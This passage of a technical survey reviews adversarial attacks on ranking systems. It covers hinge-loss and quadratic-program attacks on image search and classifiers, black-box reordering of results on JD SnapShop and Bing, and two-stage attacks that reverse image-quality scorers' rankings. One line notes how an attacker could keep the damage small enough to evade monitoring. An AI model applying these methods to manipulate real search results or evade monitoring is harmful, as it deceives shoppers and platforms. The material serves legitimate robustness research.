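Gradients can also be too large. Training on a known order usually uses cross-entropy, which takes the logarithm of the entries in the soft matrix. With a softmax matrix, an item placed confidently in the wrong position gets a gradient proportional to $1/\tau$, while one placed confidently in the right position gets almost none. In *Newton Losses*, Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2024) plotted the gradients of the NeuralSort and logistic sorting-network losses as one of five scores varied, and the gradients exploded when the scores were far apart.

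Their remedy uses the curvature of the loss, meaning how fast its gradient changes. Let $s$ be the scores, $g$ the gradient of the loss with respect to them, and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives, averaged over the training batch. The program first computes improved scores with one step of Newton's method,

$$s^{*}=s-(H+\lambda I)^{-1}g,$$

and then trains the network by ordinary gradient descent on $\tfrac12\|s^{*}-s\|^2$, treating $s^{*}$ as a fixed target. The constant $\lambda$ keeps the step from becoming huge where the curvature is close to zero. This is much cheaper than applying Newton's method to the network itself, because a list has only a few scores while the network may have millions of parameters.

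When second derivatives are unavailable or slow to compute, Petersen and colleagues replace $H$ with the average of $gg^{\top}$, known as the empirical Fisher matrix. For one score and one training example, the gradient $g$ becomes $g/(g^2+\lambda)$. With $\lambda=0.1$, gradients of 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01 become 0.10, 0.91, 0.91 and 0.10, so a thousandfold range shrinks to about ninefold. A gradient of exactly zero stays at zero, so the method can't produce a usable gradient for a projection whose strength is below the smallest gap.

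On lists of five handwritten numbers, the Fisher version raised the average share of lists that NeuralSort ordered perfectly from 71.3% to 83.9% over ten runs, and the version with second derivatives raised it to 83.3%. Training took a little over an hour without either change. The Fisher matrix added one minute, and second derivatives added five. For sorting networks on lists of ten, however, second derivatives increased training time from 1 hour 43 minutes to 6 hours 17 minutes.

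NeuralSort's improvement seems less impressive given that Grover and colleagues had already reported 83.7%. Petersen and colleagues tried no baseline temperature above 10, so better tuning might achieve much of the gain. The monotonic sorting network, which already had better-behaved gradients, gained far less. On lists of 15, its score rose from 30.8% to 32.3%, which is less than the variation between runs.

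The Fisher version does not improve a PGD attack on a single list. With one list in the batch, the formula reduces to $g/(\|g\|^2+\lambda)$, which has the same direction as $g$, and PGD discards the length. Second derivatives can change the direction, but they require more computation per step.

### Running time and memory

Antczak and colleagues timed several operators on one Nvidia GH200 processor. Computing a top-k mask for a million scores took Fast LapSum 0.92 milliseconds, without the backward pass. They also measured the forward and backward passes together, with k set to half the list. These are the median times in milliseconds:

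| Operator | 1,000 scores | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast LapSum | 0.63 | 1.59 | 1.65 | 2.56 |
| LapSum | 0.56 | 0.63 | 4.37 | 46.58 |
| DFTopK | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 6.55 |
| Random noise | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 3.88 |
| Optimal-transport top-k | 29.83 | 29.20 | 28.94 | 28.69 |
| SoftSort | 0.56 | 3.80 | too large | too large |
| NeuralSort | 0.66 | 4.91 | too large | too large |

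Antczak and colleagues estimated from the size of the matrices that NeuralSort and SoftSort exceed the memory limit at 100,000 scores or more. One single-precision 100,000 × 100,000 matrix takes 40 GB, and the processor cannot hold three of them.

Fast LapSum has a clear advantage only on very long lists, and at 10,000 scores it was slower than the original LapSum. The random-noise method was fastest up to 100,000 scores, but its computation grows with the number of draws, and its gradient is very noisy with only a few draws. NeuralSort and SoftSort compute a full ordering in this test, while the other methods only have to select the top k.

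A program that keeps only the sorted values can be much faster than one that builds a matrix. On a consumer graphics card, Paulus and colleagues soft-sorted 4,096 values with a sorting network in 1.0 millisecond, which is about 3.8 times as long as an exact sort took. SoftSort took 16 milliseconds and NeuralSort took 37.

Straight-through training doesn't save memory. *Shiva-DiT* (2026), a paper on selecting parts of an image inside an image generator, reports how much memory each selection operator keeps for the backward pass. NeuralSort's memory grew from 55 MB at 1,024 items to 571 MB at 4,096. A straight-through version, which used the hard selection in the forward pass, needed 581 MB at 4,096 because the gradient still went through the soft matrix. Memory for optimal-transport top-k grew only in proportion to the number of items, from 29 to 114 MB.

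These comparisons leave out the permutahedron projection. Its main bottleneck on a GPU is isotonic regression, the step that pools scores into blocks. *Merge Hulls Without Copying Vertices* (2026) introduces a GPU solver for this step. In a synthetic test with 256 queries of 1,000 items each and a Spearman loss, a complete training step ran 1.7 to 3.1 times faster with this solver than with Torchsort. The scoring network in that test was very small, so the gain would be smaller in a system with a large image or language model.

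### What an attack needs

Petersen and colleagues trained for 100,000 steps on batches of 100, while the pixel attack by Antczak and colleagues ran for at most 500 steps on one image. At the speeds in the table above, 500 passes through the operator take 0.2 to 15 seconds for a list of 10,000 scores. For a million scores, they take 1.3 seconds with Fast LapSum and 23 seconds with the original LapSum. Speed is therefore rarely a reason for an attacker to choose one surrogate over another.

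The gaps between scores matter more to an attacker than to a developer. A developer trains on thousands of lists, and some of them always contain near-ties, so even a low temperature provides some gradient at every step. An attacker has one list with fixed gaps. If the target item trails its nearest rival by 20 times the temperature, the gradient effectively vanishes, and no other list can make up for it. In a white-box attack, however, the attacker can check the gaps first and set the temperature to match.

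An attacker can also tolerate a larger approximation error than the training results suggest. The surrogate only has to point towards a better position, because the attacker can sort the exact scores after every step and keep the image with the best hard rank. This check is essential when the attacker perturbs a query, because doing so changes every score and can lower the surrogate loss by widening or narrowing the gaps between scores without changing their order.

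## Attacks that move chosen items or impose a chosen order

Many attacks don't need a soft rank, so they have no temperature to match to the gaps between scores. A seller who wants item C to overtake item B can minimize the hinge loss $\max(0,s_B-s_C)$. To put C first, the seller adds one hinge for each rival. In the running example, A, B and C have scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.9, so the loss is 1.1 + 0.1 = 1.2. Its slope with respect to C's score is −2, one unit for each rival ahead. The slope changes to −1 when C passes B and to 0 when C passes A.

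Unlike the slope of a soft rank, this slope doesn't fade when a rival is far ahead, so a rival out of reach unfortunately counts as much as a close one. In the earlier example with two queries, the hinge loss falls by 0.1 if C overtakes the close rival and by 0.25 if C only gains on the distant one. The optimiser therefore moves C towards the distant rival, which changes no rank, whereas a soft rank at temperature 0.1 correctly led it to overtake the close one.

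### Moving an item by changing its image or the query

In 2020, Zhou and colleagues used hinge losses to attack image search. Their target systems convert every image into an embedding and rank the database images, called candidates, by their distance $d$ from the query image, with the nearest first. In a candidate attack, the attacker perturbs one candidate $c$ to improve its rank for a set of queries $Q$. With $X$ for the whole database, the loss is

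$$L=\sum_{q\in Q}\sum_{x\in X}\max\big(0,\;d(q,c)-d(q,x)\big).$$

Swapping the two distances gives a loss for pushing the candidate down, which a seller could use against a competitor's product. In a query attack, the attacker perturbs the query instead of the candidate, and the outer sum runs over the candidates to be moved. A company that handles a shopper's photo before it reaches the search engine could do this.

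Each candidate ahead of $c$ contributes the same gradient, so the gradient of the candidate attack is

$$\nabla L=\sum_{q\in Q}(r_q-1)\,\nabla d(q,c),$$

where $r_q$ is the exact rank of $c$ for query $q$. With a single query, this is a positive multiple of the gradient of the distance, so PGD takes the same steps as an attack that simply moves the image towards the query, until the image ranks first and the gradient becomes zero. With several queries, the ranks act as weights. An image that ranks 500th for one query and third for another gets weights of 499 and 2, so the attack concentrates on the query where the image ranks worst.

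Zhou and colleagues ran 10 to 30 PGD steps on handwritten digits (MNIST), small greyscale images of clothes (Fashion-MNIST) and eBay product photos (Stanford Online Products). They report an item's rank as a percentage of the list length, so 0 is the top and 100 the bottom. The column headings give the largest allowed change to a pixel, where pixel values range from 0 to 1.

| Attack | Before | MNIST, 0.3 | Fashion-MNIST, 0.3 | Products, 0.01 | Products, 0.06 |
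|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise a candidate for 1 query | 50 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Raise a candidate for 10 queries | 50 | 17.9 | 21.5 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| Lower a candidate for 1 query | about 2 | 93.9 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 100.0 |
| Perturb the query to raise 1 candidate | 50 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 4.8 | 1.1 |
| Perturb the query to raise 10 candidates | 50 | 32.1 | 31.7 | 25.8 | 17.6 |
| Perturb the query to lower 1 candidate | 0.5 | 8.6 | 12.6 | 54.9 | 73.8 |

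The product photos were by far the easiest to attack. A limit of 0.01 lets a pixel change by less than three of the 255 brightness steps, while 0.3 allows about 77, which is easy to see. Raising an image's rank for ten randomly chosen queries is harder than for one, because its embedding has to be close to those of all ten.

Some of these attacks are less useful than their percentages make them look. The Fashion-MNIST test set has 10,000 images, so an average of 1.3% is about position 130, far below the first page of results, though a few failed attacks could account for much of that average. The product photo test set has about 60,000 images, so an average that rounds to 0.0% is about position 30 or better.

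Attacks computed on one network were much weaker on another. On MNIST, perturbing a candidate for one query brought its rank to 2.2% when the attack used gradients from the target network, a ResNet-18, but to only 31.3% when it was computed on a smaller network. Query attacks barely transferred, leaving the chosen candidate between 40% and 46%. Zhou and colleagues also found a single perturbation that moved unseen MNIST images from 50% to 18.5%.

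### Keeping the other results in place

Changing a query moves every item in the list. A perturbed photo of a lamp might return shelves and toasters, which makes the results useless to the shopper. Zhou and colleagues therefore take the five candidates most relevant to the original query, apart from those they want to move, and add a second hinge loss that keeps them near the top:

$$L=L_{\text{move}}+\xi\,L_{\text{keep}}.$$

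The weight $\xi$ controls how much the attack gives up to keep those five in place. These are the average ranks, in per cent, on MNIST with a limit of 0.3:

| Weight $\xi$ | Raised candidate | Five kept candidates | Lowered candidate | Five kept candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 33.6 | 94.1 | 89.4 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 3.6 | 55.5 | 35.6 |
| 100 | 14.1 | 0.6 | 8.6 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 37.9 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.1 |

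Lowering a candidate conflicts with the second loss. The candidate starts near the top, so its embedding is close to the query and probably close to the five kept candidates. Moving the query away from the candidate usually moves it away from those five too. The earlier figure of 8.6% for lowering a candidate on MNIST therefore reflects the weight of 100 that Zhou and colleagues chose, and is a poor measure of the model's robustness. Without the second loss, the same attack pushed the candidate to 94.1%.

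*Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2021), an extended version of this work, replaces the fixed weight with one that grows exponentially as the kept candidates fall in rank. On Fashion-MNIST, the kept candidates stayed within the top 0.7% at a limit of about 0.3, but the attack raised its chosen candidate only from 50% to 40.3%. With the fixed weight, the chosen candidate reached 6.3%, while the kept ones fell to as low as 8.3%. The two experiments used different networks, so the comparison is rough.

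### Imposing an order on several items

Raising or lowering items doesn't control their order relative to one another. In the Order Attack of 2021, Zhou and colleagues perturb the query so that chosen candidates appear in a specified order, such as A, E, D, C, B. They turn this order into a chain of inequalities, with A closest to the query, then E, and so on. With $c_1,\ldots,c_k$ for the candidates in the desired order, the loss adds a hinge for every pair:

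$$L_{\text{order}}=\sum_{i<j}\max\big(0,\;d(q,c_i)-d(q,c_j)\big).$$

Five candidates form ten pairs, and 25 form 300. The full attack adds the hinge loss that keeps the chosen candidates near the top, because a shopper sees only the start of the list.

Some orders are impossible however large the perturbation, because it moves only the query. For example, if three candidates' embeddings lie on a straight line at 0, 1 and 2, the middle one is always closer to the query than at least one of the outer two, so it can never come last. In such cases the attack satisfies as many of the inequalities as it can. Zhou and colleagues therefore measure success with Kendall's correlation, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. A value of 0 means that half the pairs are in the right order, as expected by chance.

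The attack tried to put the top five results for each query into a randomly chosen order, changing each pixel by at most 4/255. With access to gradients, it reached a correlation with that order of 0.412 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.448 on the product photos, so 71% and 72% of pairs were in the right order. With 25 candidates, the correlations were only 0.108 and 0.169.

The hinge loss that keeps candidates near the top again lowered the correlation. On Fashion-MNIST without it, the correlation rose to 0.561, but the average position of the five candidates fell from 3 to about 28. The average position was about 10 and the correlation 0.412 with a hinge-loss weight of 10, compared with about 6 and 0.274 with a weight of 100.

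### Finding an order by queries alone

For attacks on commercial search engines, where the attacker may see only the top $N$ results, Zhou and colleagues replace the hinge losses with a measure they call short-range ranking correlation. Each pair of chosen candidates scores +1 if it appears in the desired order, and −1 if it appears in the wrong order or if either candidate is missing from the visible list. The objective is the average over all pairs, which equals Kendall's correlation when every candidate is visible.

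Suppose the desired order is C, A, B and the search returns A, B, C. Only the pair A and B is in the right order, so the objective is (1 − 1 − 1)/3 = −1/3. If C disappears from the list, the objective is still −1/3. Bringing C back at the bottom of the list therefore doesn't raise the attacker's objective.

For five candidates the objective can take only 11 values, so it is as flat as a hard rank. The attacker sends randomly altered versions of the query and compares the results, much as the random-noise methods estimate the gradient of an exact sort. Zhou and colleagues tried several optimisers with 1,000 queries per attack. NES averages random directions, weighting each by the objective it produces, and SPSA does the same with a different distribution of random directions. These are the correlations for five candidates at a limit of 4/255:

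| Visible results | Fashion-MNIST, random search | Fashion-MNIST, NES | Fashion-MNIST, SPSA | Products, random search | Products, NES | Products, SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.309 | 0.416 | 0.407 | 0.229 | 0.283 | 0.284 |
| Top 50 | 0.316 | 0.426 | 0.407 | 0.216 | 0.283 | 0.287 |
| Top 5 | 0.289 | 0.360 | 0.360 | 0.100 | 0.139 | 0.154 |

On Fashion-MNIST, NES matched the white-box attack's 0.412 and left the candidates higher in the ranking, at an average position of about 4 instead of 10. The white-box attack was limited to 24 steps, each changing every pixel by 1/255, and Zhou and colleagues suspect that this step size was too coarse for the dataset's tightly packed embeddings.

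A larger perturbation can make the attack less effective. With the top 50 product photos visible, the correlation for NES dropped from 0.283 at a perturbation limit of 4/255 to 0.152 at 16/255, because more of the chosen candidates fell out of the top 50.

Zhou and colleagues then tested the attack on JD SnapShop, the image search of a large Chinese online retailer, which returned 50 products per query and allowed each user 500 queries a day. In one example with a limit of 1/255, they needed 200 queries to rearrange the top five results from A, B, C, D, E to A, E, D, C, B. The attack didn't use the similarity scores, which had to change only slightly. A's score fell from 0.713 to 0.696, while the other four scores ranged from 0.570 to 0.634 before the attack and from 0.572 to 0.590 after it.

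Average results were weaker. Over 200 attacks of 100 queries each, the correlation was 0.187 for ten candidates, which means about 59% of pairs were in the right order, and 0.039 for 25. On Microsoft's Bing Visual Search, with a limit of 8/255, the correlations were 0.452 for five candidates, 0.152 for ten and 0.001 for 25. The attack can therefore disturb the order of a few top products on a real platform, but it has almost no control over a longer list. It also fails when products have identical scores, which happened with some searches on JD.

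### Forcing the top K classes of a classifier

An image classifier gives every class a score, so its output is a ranking too. In an ordered top-K attack, the attacker specifies which K classes should come first and in what order. Paniagua, Grainger and Wu (2023), in *QuadAttacK*, compare their own method with two earlier ones by Zhang and Wu. One of the earlier methods extends the hinge loss. With $t_1,\ldots,t_K$ for the wanted classes in order, it is

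$$L=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\max\Big(0,\;\max_{j\notin\{t_1,\ldots,t_i\}}s_j-\min_{t\in\{t_1,\ldots,t_i\}}s_t\Big).$$

The loss is zero only if the top wanted class outscores every other class, the top two outscore all the rest, and so on up to K.

This loss can undo an order that is already right. In the example that Paniagua and colleagues give, there are five classes, the wanted order is 2, 3, 1 and the current order is 4, 2, 3, 5, 1. The three wanted classes are already in the right order relative to one another, and the attack only has to move them above 4 and 5. The table adds scores to this example:

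| Class | Current score | After a bad step | Quadratic-program target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 4.225 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 4.6 | 4.025 |
| 1 | 2.9 | 4.8 | 3.825 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 4.2 | 3.625 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Class 4 has the highest score, so each of the three terms subtracts a wanted class's score from class 4's. The loss is (5.0 − 4.0) + (5.0 − 3.8) + (5.0 − 2.9) = 4.3. A gradient step on the scores would lower class 4's score and raise those of classes 2, 3 and 1 equally, and no term compares the wanted classes with one another. But the attacker can't change the scores directly, and a change to the image that raises all three may raise class 1's score the most.

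After the bad step in the table, the order is 1, 3, 2, 4, 5, so the wanted classes are exactly reversed even though the loss has fallen from 4.3 to 0.8. The loss does penalise the new mistake, and later steps will lower class 1 and raise class 2, but an attack with only 30 or 60 steps can't correct many such mistakes. The pairwise hinges of the Order Attack have the same weakness, because an inequality that is already satisfied contributes no gradient to keep a step from violating it.

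The other earlier method, adversarial distillation, sets a target probability for every class in advance, with the wanted classes on top in the right order. It then minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the classifier's output and these targets. This protects the order better, but it also specifies probabilities for classes the attacker doesn't care about. In the example, it would fix the order of 4 and 5.

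### QuadAttacK: the order as a set of constraints

Paniagua and colleagues keep the inequalities as constraints. They use the fact that a classifier's last layer is linear, so the scores are $s=Az+b$, where $z$ is the list of features that the rest of the network computes from the image. Each step of the attack begins by finding the features $\hat z$ closest to the current $z$ that give the wanted order:

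$$\min_{\hat z}\|\hat z-z\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad s_2-s_3,\;\;s_3-s_1,\;\;s_1-s_4,\;\;s_1-s_5\;\ge 0.2,\qquad s=A\hat z+b.$$

This quadratic program minimises a squared distance under linear constraints, and standard software solves it exactly. The margin of 0.2 keeps the solution away from ties. With 1,000 classes, there are 999 constraints for any K.

The attacker then takes one gradient step on the image to reduce the distance between $z$ and $\hat z$ while keeping the perturbation small, and solves a new quadratic program at the next step.

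The last column of the table shows the solution in the simplest case, where the features are the scores themselves. The program then reduces to the pooling procedure used for soft ranks on the permutahedron. It pools classes 2, 3, 1 and 4, spaces them 0.2 apart and leaves class 5 unchanged. The wanted classes all rise and keep the order 2, 3, 1, while class 4 falls.

The target always has the right order, but the image may not reach it, because the rest of the network is not linear and each step covers only part of the distance. The distance to $\hat z$ is a surrogate loss in the sense used here, although Paniagua and colleagues describe their method as free of hand-crafted surrogate losses. It is, however, zero exactly when all the constraints hold.

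They tested the methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with randomly chosen target classes. For K = 5, each attack tried nine settings of the trade-off between success and perturbation size, with 30 steps for each. For K = 10 and 20, it had one setting and 60 steps. The table gives average success rates in per cent, with the hinge loss first, then distillation, then QuadAttacK:

| Classifier | K = 5 | K = 10 | K = 20 |
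|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 42.2, 95.0, 99.5 | 0, 10.0, 99.8 | 0, 0, 25.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 85.7, 96.9, 99.3 | 13.9, 51.1, 99.6 | 0, 0, 91.8 |
| ViT-B | 10.7, 45.8, 75.3 | 0, 0, 84.8 | 0, 0, 59.6 |
| DEiT-S | 22.0, 72.7, 95.3 | 0, 5.3, 97.8 | 0, 0, 75.0 |

QuadAttacK did better on ViT-B with ten classes than with five because it ran for 60 consecutive steps instead of 30. For K = 1, which involves no ordering, all three methods succeeded about 99% of the time or more.

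The same number of steps can take different amounts of time, because solving a quadratic program takes longer than computing a hinge loss. On ResNet-50, QuadAttacK completed 2.5 steps per second and distillation completed 32. But distillation still usually failed when it had more steps. For K = 10, it succeeded in 20.2% of cases with nine settings of 60 steps each, which take about 17 seconds in total at that speed. QuadAttacK succeeded in 99.8% with a single run of 60 steps, which takes about 24 seconds. The comparison didn't include a single 540-step run of distillation, which might have helped more than nine short ones.

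These attacks minimise the perturbation instead of keeping it under a fixed limit, so longer lists also required larger changes. On ResNet-50, the largest change to any pixel averaged 0.014 for one class, 0.056 for ten and 0.094 (about 24 of the 255 brightness steps) for twenty. Paniagua and colleagues add that their perturbations don't transfer easily to other networks, because each quadratic program uses the features of one model.

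### Changing which labels appear in the top k

Photo-tagging systems often attach several labels to an image and show the k with the highest scores. An attacker may want to remove the correct labels from this set without caring about the order. This requires the highest-scoring correct label to score no more than the label at position $k+1$. Hu, Ke and colleagues (2021), in *TkML-AP*, start from the hinge loss

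$$\max\Big(0,\;\max_{y\in Y}s_y-s_{[k+1]}\Big),$$

where $Y$ is the set of correct labels and $s_{[k+1]}$ is the score at position $k+1$. This loss already has a gradient, because sorted values have useful slopes, but the gradient involves only two labels at a time.

Hu and colleagues spread the gradient over more labels by using the fact that the average of the m largest numbers in a list is at least the m-th largest. Suppose k = 1 and the correct label, "dog", scores 0.9, while "cat" scores 0.5 and "chair" scores 0.4. Dog has to fall level with cat, so the hinge loss is 0.4. The gaps between dog and the other two labels are 0.4 and 0.5, and their average, 0.45, is an upper bound on the hinge loss. The gradient of this bound raises the scores of both cat and chair and lowers dog's.

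A program can compute such averages without sorting, using the identity that NeuralSort starts from. That identity expresses the sum of the k largest scores as a minimum over a threshold $\lambda$, which the attacker updates along with the image. The bound is stricter than the attack needs, because it reaches zero only when the correct labels have the lowest score in the whole list. Hu and colleagues avoid this by checking the exact top k after every step and stopping once the attack has succeeded.

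An attacker can also choose the k labels that should appear. The loss is then the sum of the k largest scores minus the sum of the chosen labels' scores, which is zero only when the chosen labels fill the top k. To force cat and chair into the top 2 in the example, the loss is (0.9 + 0.5) − (0.5 + 0.4) = 0.5. With the identity, it becomes a set of hinges around a shared threshold:

$$\sum_{j\ \text{chosen}}\max(0,\lambda-s_j)+\sum_{j\ \text{not chosen}}\max(0,s_j-\lambda).$$

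Chosen labels below the threshold rise and other labels above it fall. Hu and colleagues compared this loss with a single hinge between the highest-scoring unwanted label and the lowest-scoring chosen one. The figures are success rates in per cent for k = 10 on two photo collections, PASCAL VOC with 20 possible labels and MS COCO with 80:

| Chosen labels | VOC, single hinge | VOC, all labels | COCO, single hinge | COCO, all labels |
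|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring wrong labels | 84.2 | 86.4 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| Random wrong labels | 67.7 | 76.4 | 84.2 | 94.5 |
| Lowest-scoring wrong labels | 39.1 | 57.0 | 59.0 | 73.1 |

The advantage grows as the task gets harder, with perturbations at most about 5% larger. However, the success measure is lenient. Hu and colleagues count either kind of attack as successful once the top k is missing at least one correct label and includes at least one incorrect one, so an attack can succeed while some correct labels remain in the top k, or before all the chosen labels have entered it.

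*When Measures are Unreliable* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that removes only selected correct labels from the top k and uses a second loss of this kind to keep the others there. Measures of the whole list, such as NDCG, then fall less than under an attack that ignores the other correct labels.

An attack on the top k also depends on knowing k. When Hu and colleagues removed correct labels from the top 3, they succeeded on 99.6% of VOC images and all COCO images. The same attack succeeded on only 3.6% of VOC images and 26.5% of COCO images when the system showed five labels, and on 0.3% and 3.9% when it showed ten. The attack stops as soon as it succeeds for the top 3, so the labels it has pushed out often sit at position 4 or 5. An attacker who is unsure of k would do better to assume a large value, because a label outside the top 10 is also outside the top 3.

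## Attacks on a measure of the whole list

Some attackers want to make the ranking as a whole unreliable and don't care where any particular item ends up. They try to lower a measure such as Spearman correlation or average precision, and many different orders can give the same low value. For three items, the orders B, C, A and C, A, B both have a Spearman correlation of −0.5 with A, B, C. Average precision is lowest whenever every irrelevant item ranks above every relevant one, whatever the order within each group.

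An attacker could write one bad order as pairwise inequalities, as in the Order Attack, but a small perturbation can rarely satisfy all of them, and the inequalities don't indicate which ones matter most. In a list of ten, moving the top item to the bottom reverses nine pairs and lowers the Spearman correlation from 1 to 0.45. Reversing the order within three groups of three neighbours also reverses nine pairs, but lowers the correlation only to 0.85. A loss that counts reversed pairs has the same value for both results, while a loss built from the Spearman correlation rates the first as the stronger attack.

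### Target scores first, images second

A no-reference image-quality scorer rates a photograph, here from 0 to 100, without access to an undistorted original. Developers usually test the scorer by measuring the Spearman correlation between its scores and people's average ratings of the same photographs. Earlier attacks tried to change each score as much as possible, which needn't affect this correlation. Adding 15 points to every score, for example, leaves their order, and therefore the correlation, unchanged.

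Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Score Changes*, attack the correlation directly, in two stages. The first stage ignores the images and looks for a list of target scores $\hat s$ that correlates as negatively as possible with the model's original scores $s$:

$$\min_{\hat s}\ \rho(\hat s,s)-\lambda_1\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat s)-\lambda_2\,\mathrm{MSE}(\hat s,s).$$

The second term spreads the targets out, and the third moves each target far from the original score. The attacker needs no human ratings, because the correlation $\rho$ compares the targets with the model's own scores. Yang and colleagues make $\rho$ differentiable by computing it from the soft ranks of the permutahedron projection.

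The backward pass of that projection shows how the first term works. With $\tilde r_i$ for the soft rank of image $i$'s target, $r_i$ for its original soft rank and $\varepsilon$ for the strength, the derivative for $N$ images is

$$\frac{\partial\rho}{\partial \hat s_i}=\frac{12}{\varepsilon N(N^2-1)}\Big[(\tilde r_i-r_i)-\text{average of }(\tilde r_j-r_j)\text{ over the block of } i\Big].$$

Gradient descent therefore lowers the target of any image that has fallen further than others in its block, and raises the target of any image that has risen further. An image that has moved from ninth to second rises faster than one that has moved from second to first, so it will overtake the first-placed image. At the original scores, every difference is zero and the correlation term has no gradient, so the attacker should start the targets elsewhere, for example at random.

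In the second stage, the attacker perturbs each image separately with PGD to minimise the squared difference between its score and its target. Yang and colleagues take ten steps and allow each pixel to change by at most 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is just over one of the 255 brightness steps. (Their update formula correctly subtracts the gradient. Their pseudocode adds it, which would move each score away from its target.)

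Splitting the problem makes the first stage much smaller than a joint attack. For 232 colour images of 224 × 224 pixels, it has 232 unknowns instead of about 35 million. Yang and colleagues also want to avoid storing gradients for every image at once, but a joint attack could do this too, by computing all the scores, differentiating the correlation with respect to them, and then working backwards through the model one image at a time. Since each image affects only its own score, the correlation would give PGD only the direction in which to move that score, whereas the targets also give it a value at which to stop.

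### Keeping the targets apart

The second stage rarely hits its targets exactly, which matters when the targets are close together. Yang and colleagues give an example with three images:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Correlation with the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Close targets | 4.99 | 5.00 | 5.01 | −1 |
| Scores after the attack | 5.00 | 4.99 | 4.98 | 1 |
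| Spread-out targets | 0 | 3.99 | 5.01 | −1 |

Scores that hit the close targets exactly would completely reverse the order, but errors of at most 0.03 restore the original order, so the attack fails. The spread-out targets are at least 1.02 apart, so the order stays reversed as long as every score is within 0.51 of its target.

This is the reason for the variance term. In an ablation without the term for score changes, giving the variance more weight generally brought the order of the attacked scores closer to the order of the targets. However, variance controls the gaps between targets only indirectly. On a fixed scale, it is largest when half the targets are tied at one end and half at the other. It therefore protects the order between the two halves of the list better than the order within them. A penalty on small gaps between neighbouring targets would be more direct.

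### Results on four quality scorers

Yang and colleagues tested the attack on 232 photographs from CLIVE, a collection of pictures with real rather than simulated distortions. The table gives the Spearman correlation with human ratings before and after the attack, and the lowest correlation after any of four earlier attacks. The last two columns show how far the two-stage attack moved the average image.

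| Model | Before | Two-stage attack | Best earlier attack | Change in score | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBCNN | 0.868 | −0.716 | −0.061 | 67.5 | 110 |
| HyperIQA | 0.879 | −0.494 | 0.332 | 58.3 | 106 |
| MANIQA | 0.827 | −0.439 | 0.141 | 29.8 | 110 |
| LIQE | 0.874 | −0.526 | 0.195 | 75.0 | 112 |

The attack on DBCNN came fairly close to perfectly reversing the model's order, which would have turned 0.868 into −0.868. These figures rest on the assumption that people would rate the perturbed photographs the same as the originals, which is plausible for such small changes.

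The results on MANIQA are the best evidence that the choice of targets matters. The perceptual attack, an earlier method that tries to change each image's score as much as possible, changed MANIQA scores by the same average of 29.8 points as the two-stage attack, and its perturbations were equally hard to see by a standard measure of visual similarity. But it did far less damage to the order, leaving a correlation of 0.141, compared with −0.439 for the two-stage attack.

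The average rank changes of 106 to 112 places are close to 116, the largest possible average for 232 images. An attack reaches that maximum whenever it moves every image to the opposite half of the list, whatever the order within each half. A random order would give an average change of about 77 places. The attack must therefore have moved most images across the middle of the list.

Swapping the two halves of the list alone lowers the correlation with the original order to about −0.75 if the order within each half is random, and to about −0.5 if that order is unchanged. The weaker results on HyperIQA, MANIQA and LIQE therefore suggest that the attack largely swapped the halves without fully reversing the order within them.

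On DBCNN, most of the shortfall from a correlation of −1 arose in the first stage. The correlation between the scores before and after the attack was about −0.80, and the targets would have given a correlation only 0.04 lower. On MANIQA, the second stage was less able to reach the target scores. Many targets were close to 0, but the model's scores stayed between 5 and 60.

Yang and colleagues also steered the correlation towards preset values, with moderate error. An attacker could use this to cause a smaller drop that a monitoring system might miss.

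### How smooth the ranks should be

The strength chosen for the soft ranks matters a great deal in the first stage. Yang and colleagues optimised targets for HyperIQA at five strengths, with 100,000 steps at each. The soft correlation uses the soft ranks of the targets, and the error is its absolute difference from the exact correlation. The last row gives the root-mean-square distance between the targets and the original scores.

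| Strength | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft correlation | 0.504 | −0.769 | −0.866 | −0.830 | −0.832 |
| Approximation error | 0.017 | 0.046 | 0.061 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| Distance from original scores | 27.8 | 48.7 | 70.2 | 71.0 | 71.0 |

The attack performed by far the worst at the most accurate setting. At a strength of 0.2, the soft correlation was almost exact, but the correlation was still positive after 100,000 attack steps. At a strength of 1.0, the error was four times as large, but the attack lowered the correlation to −0.83.

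The spacing of the scores explains why the change happens where it does. If 232 scores were spread evenly over a 100-point scale, they would be 0.43 apart. A strength of 0.2 is well below that gap, so many scores are alone in their blocks and get no gradient from the correlation. Strengths of 0.6 and above exceed the gap, so most scores share a block with others. The spacing also explains the error at a strength of 1.0, where soft ranks are exact only if every gap is at least 1. A 100-point scale can't fit 232 scores that far apart.

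The soft correlation was lowest at a strength of 0.6, but Yang and colleagues used 1.0 in their main attack. The exact correlation could be above or below the soft one by the amount of the error, so it was either −0.81 or −0.93 at 0.6, and either −0.76 or −0.90 at 1.0. The test therefore doesn't show which strength is better. It also covers only the first stage, so it doesn't show how the strength affects the scores of real perturbed images.

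### Why Kendall correlation is harder to attack

The attack by Yang and colleagues was less successful when they replaced Spearman correlation with Kendall correlation in the first stage. They attribute this to the approximation. Kendall correlation compares items in pairs, so it depends on the sign of every score difference, and replacing the sign function with a smooth curve introduces a larger error than the soft ranks do.

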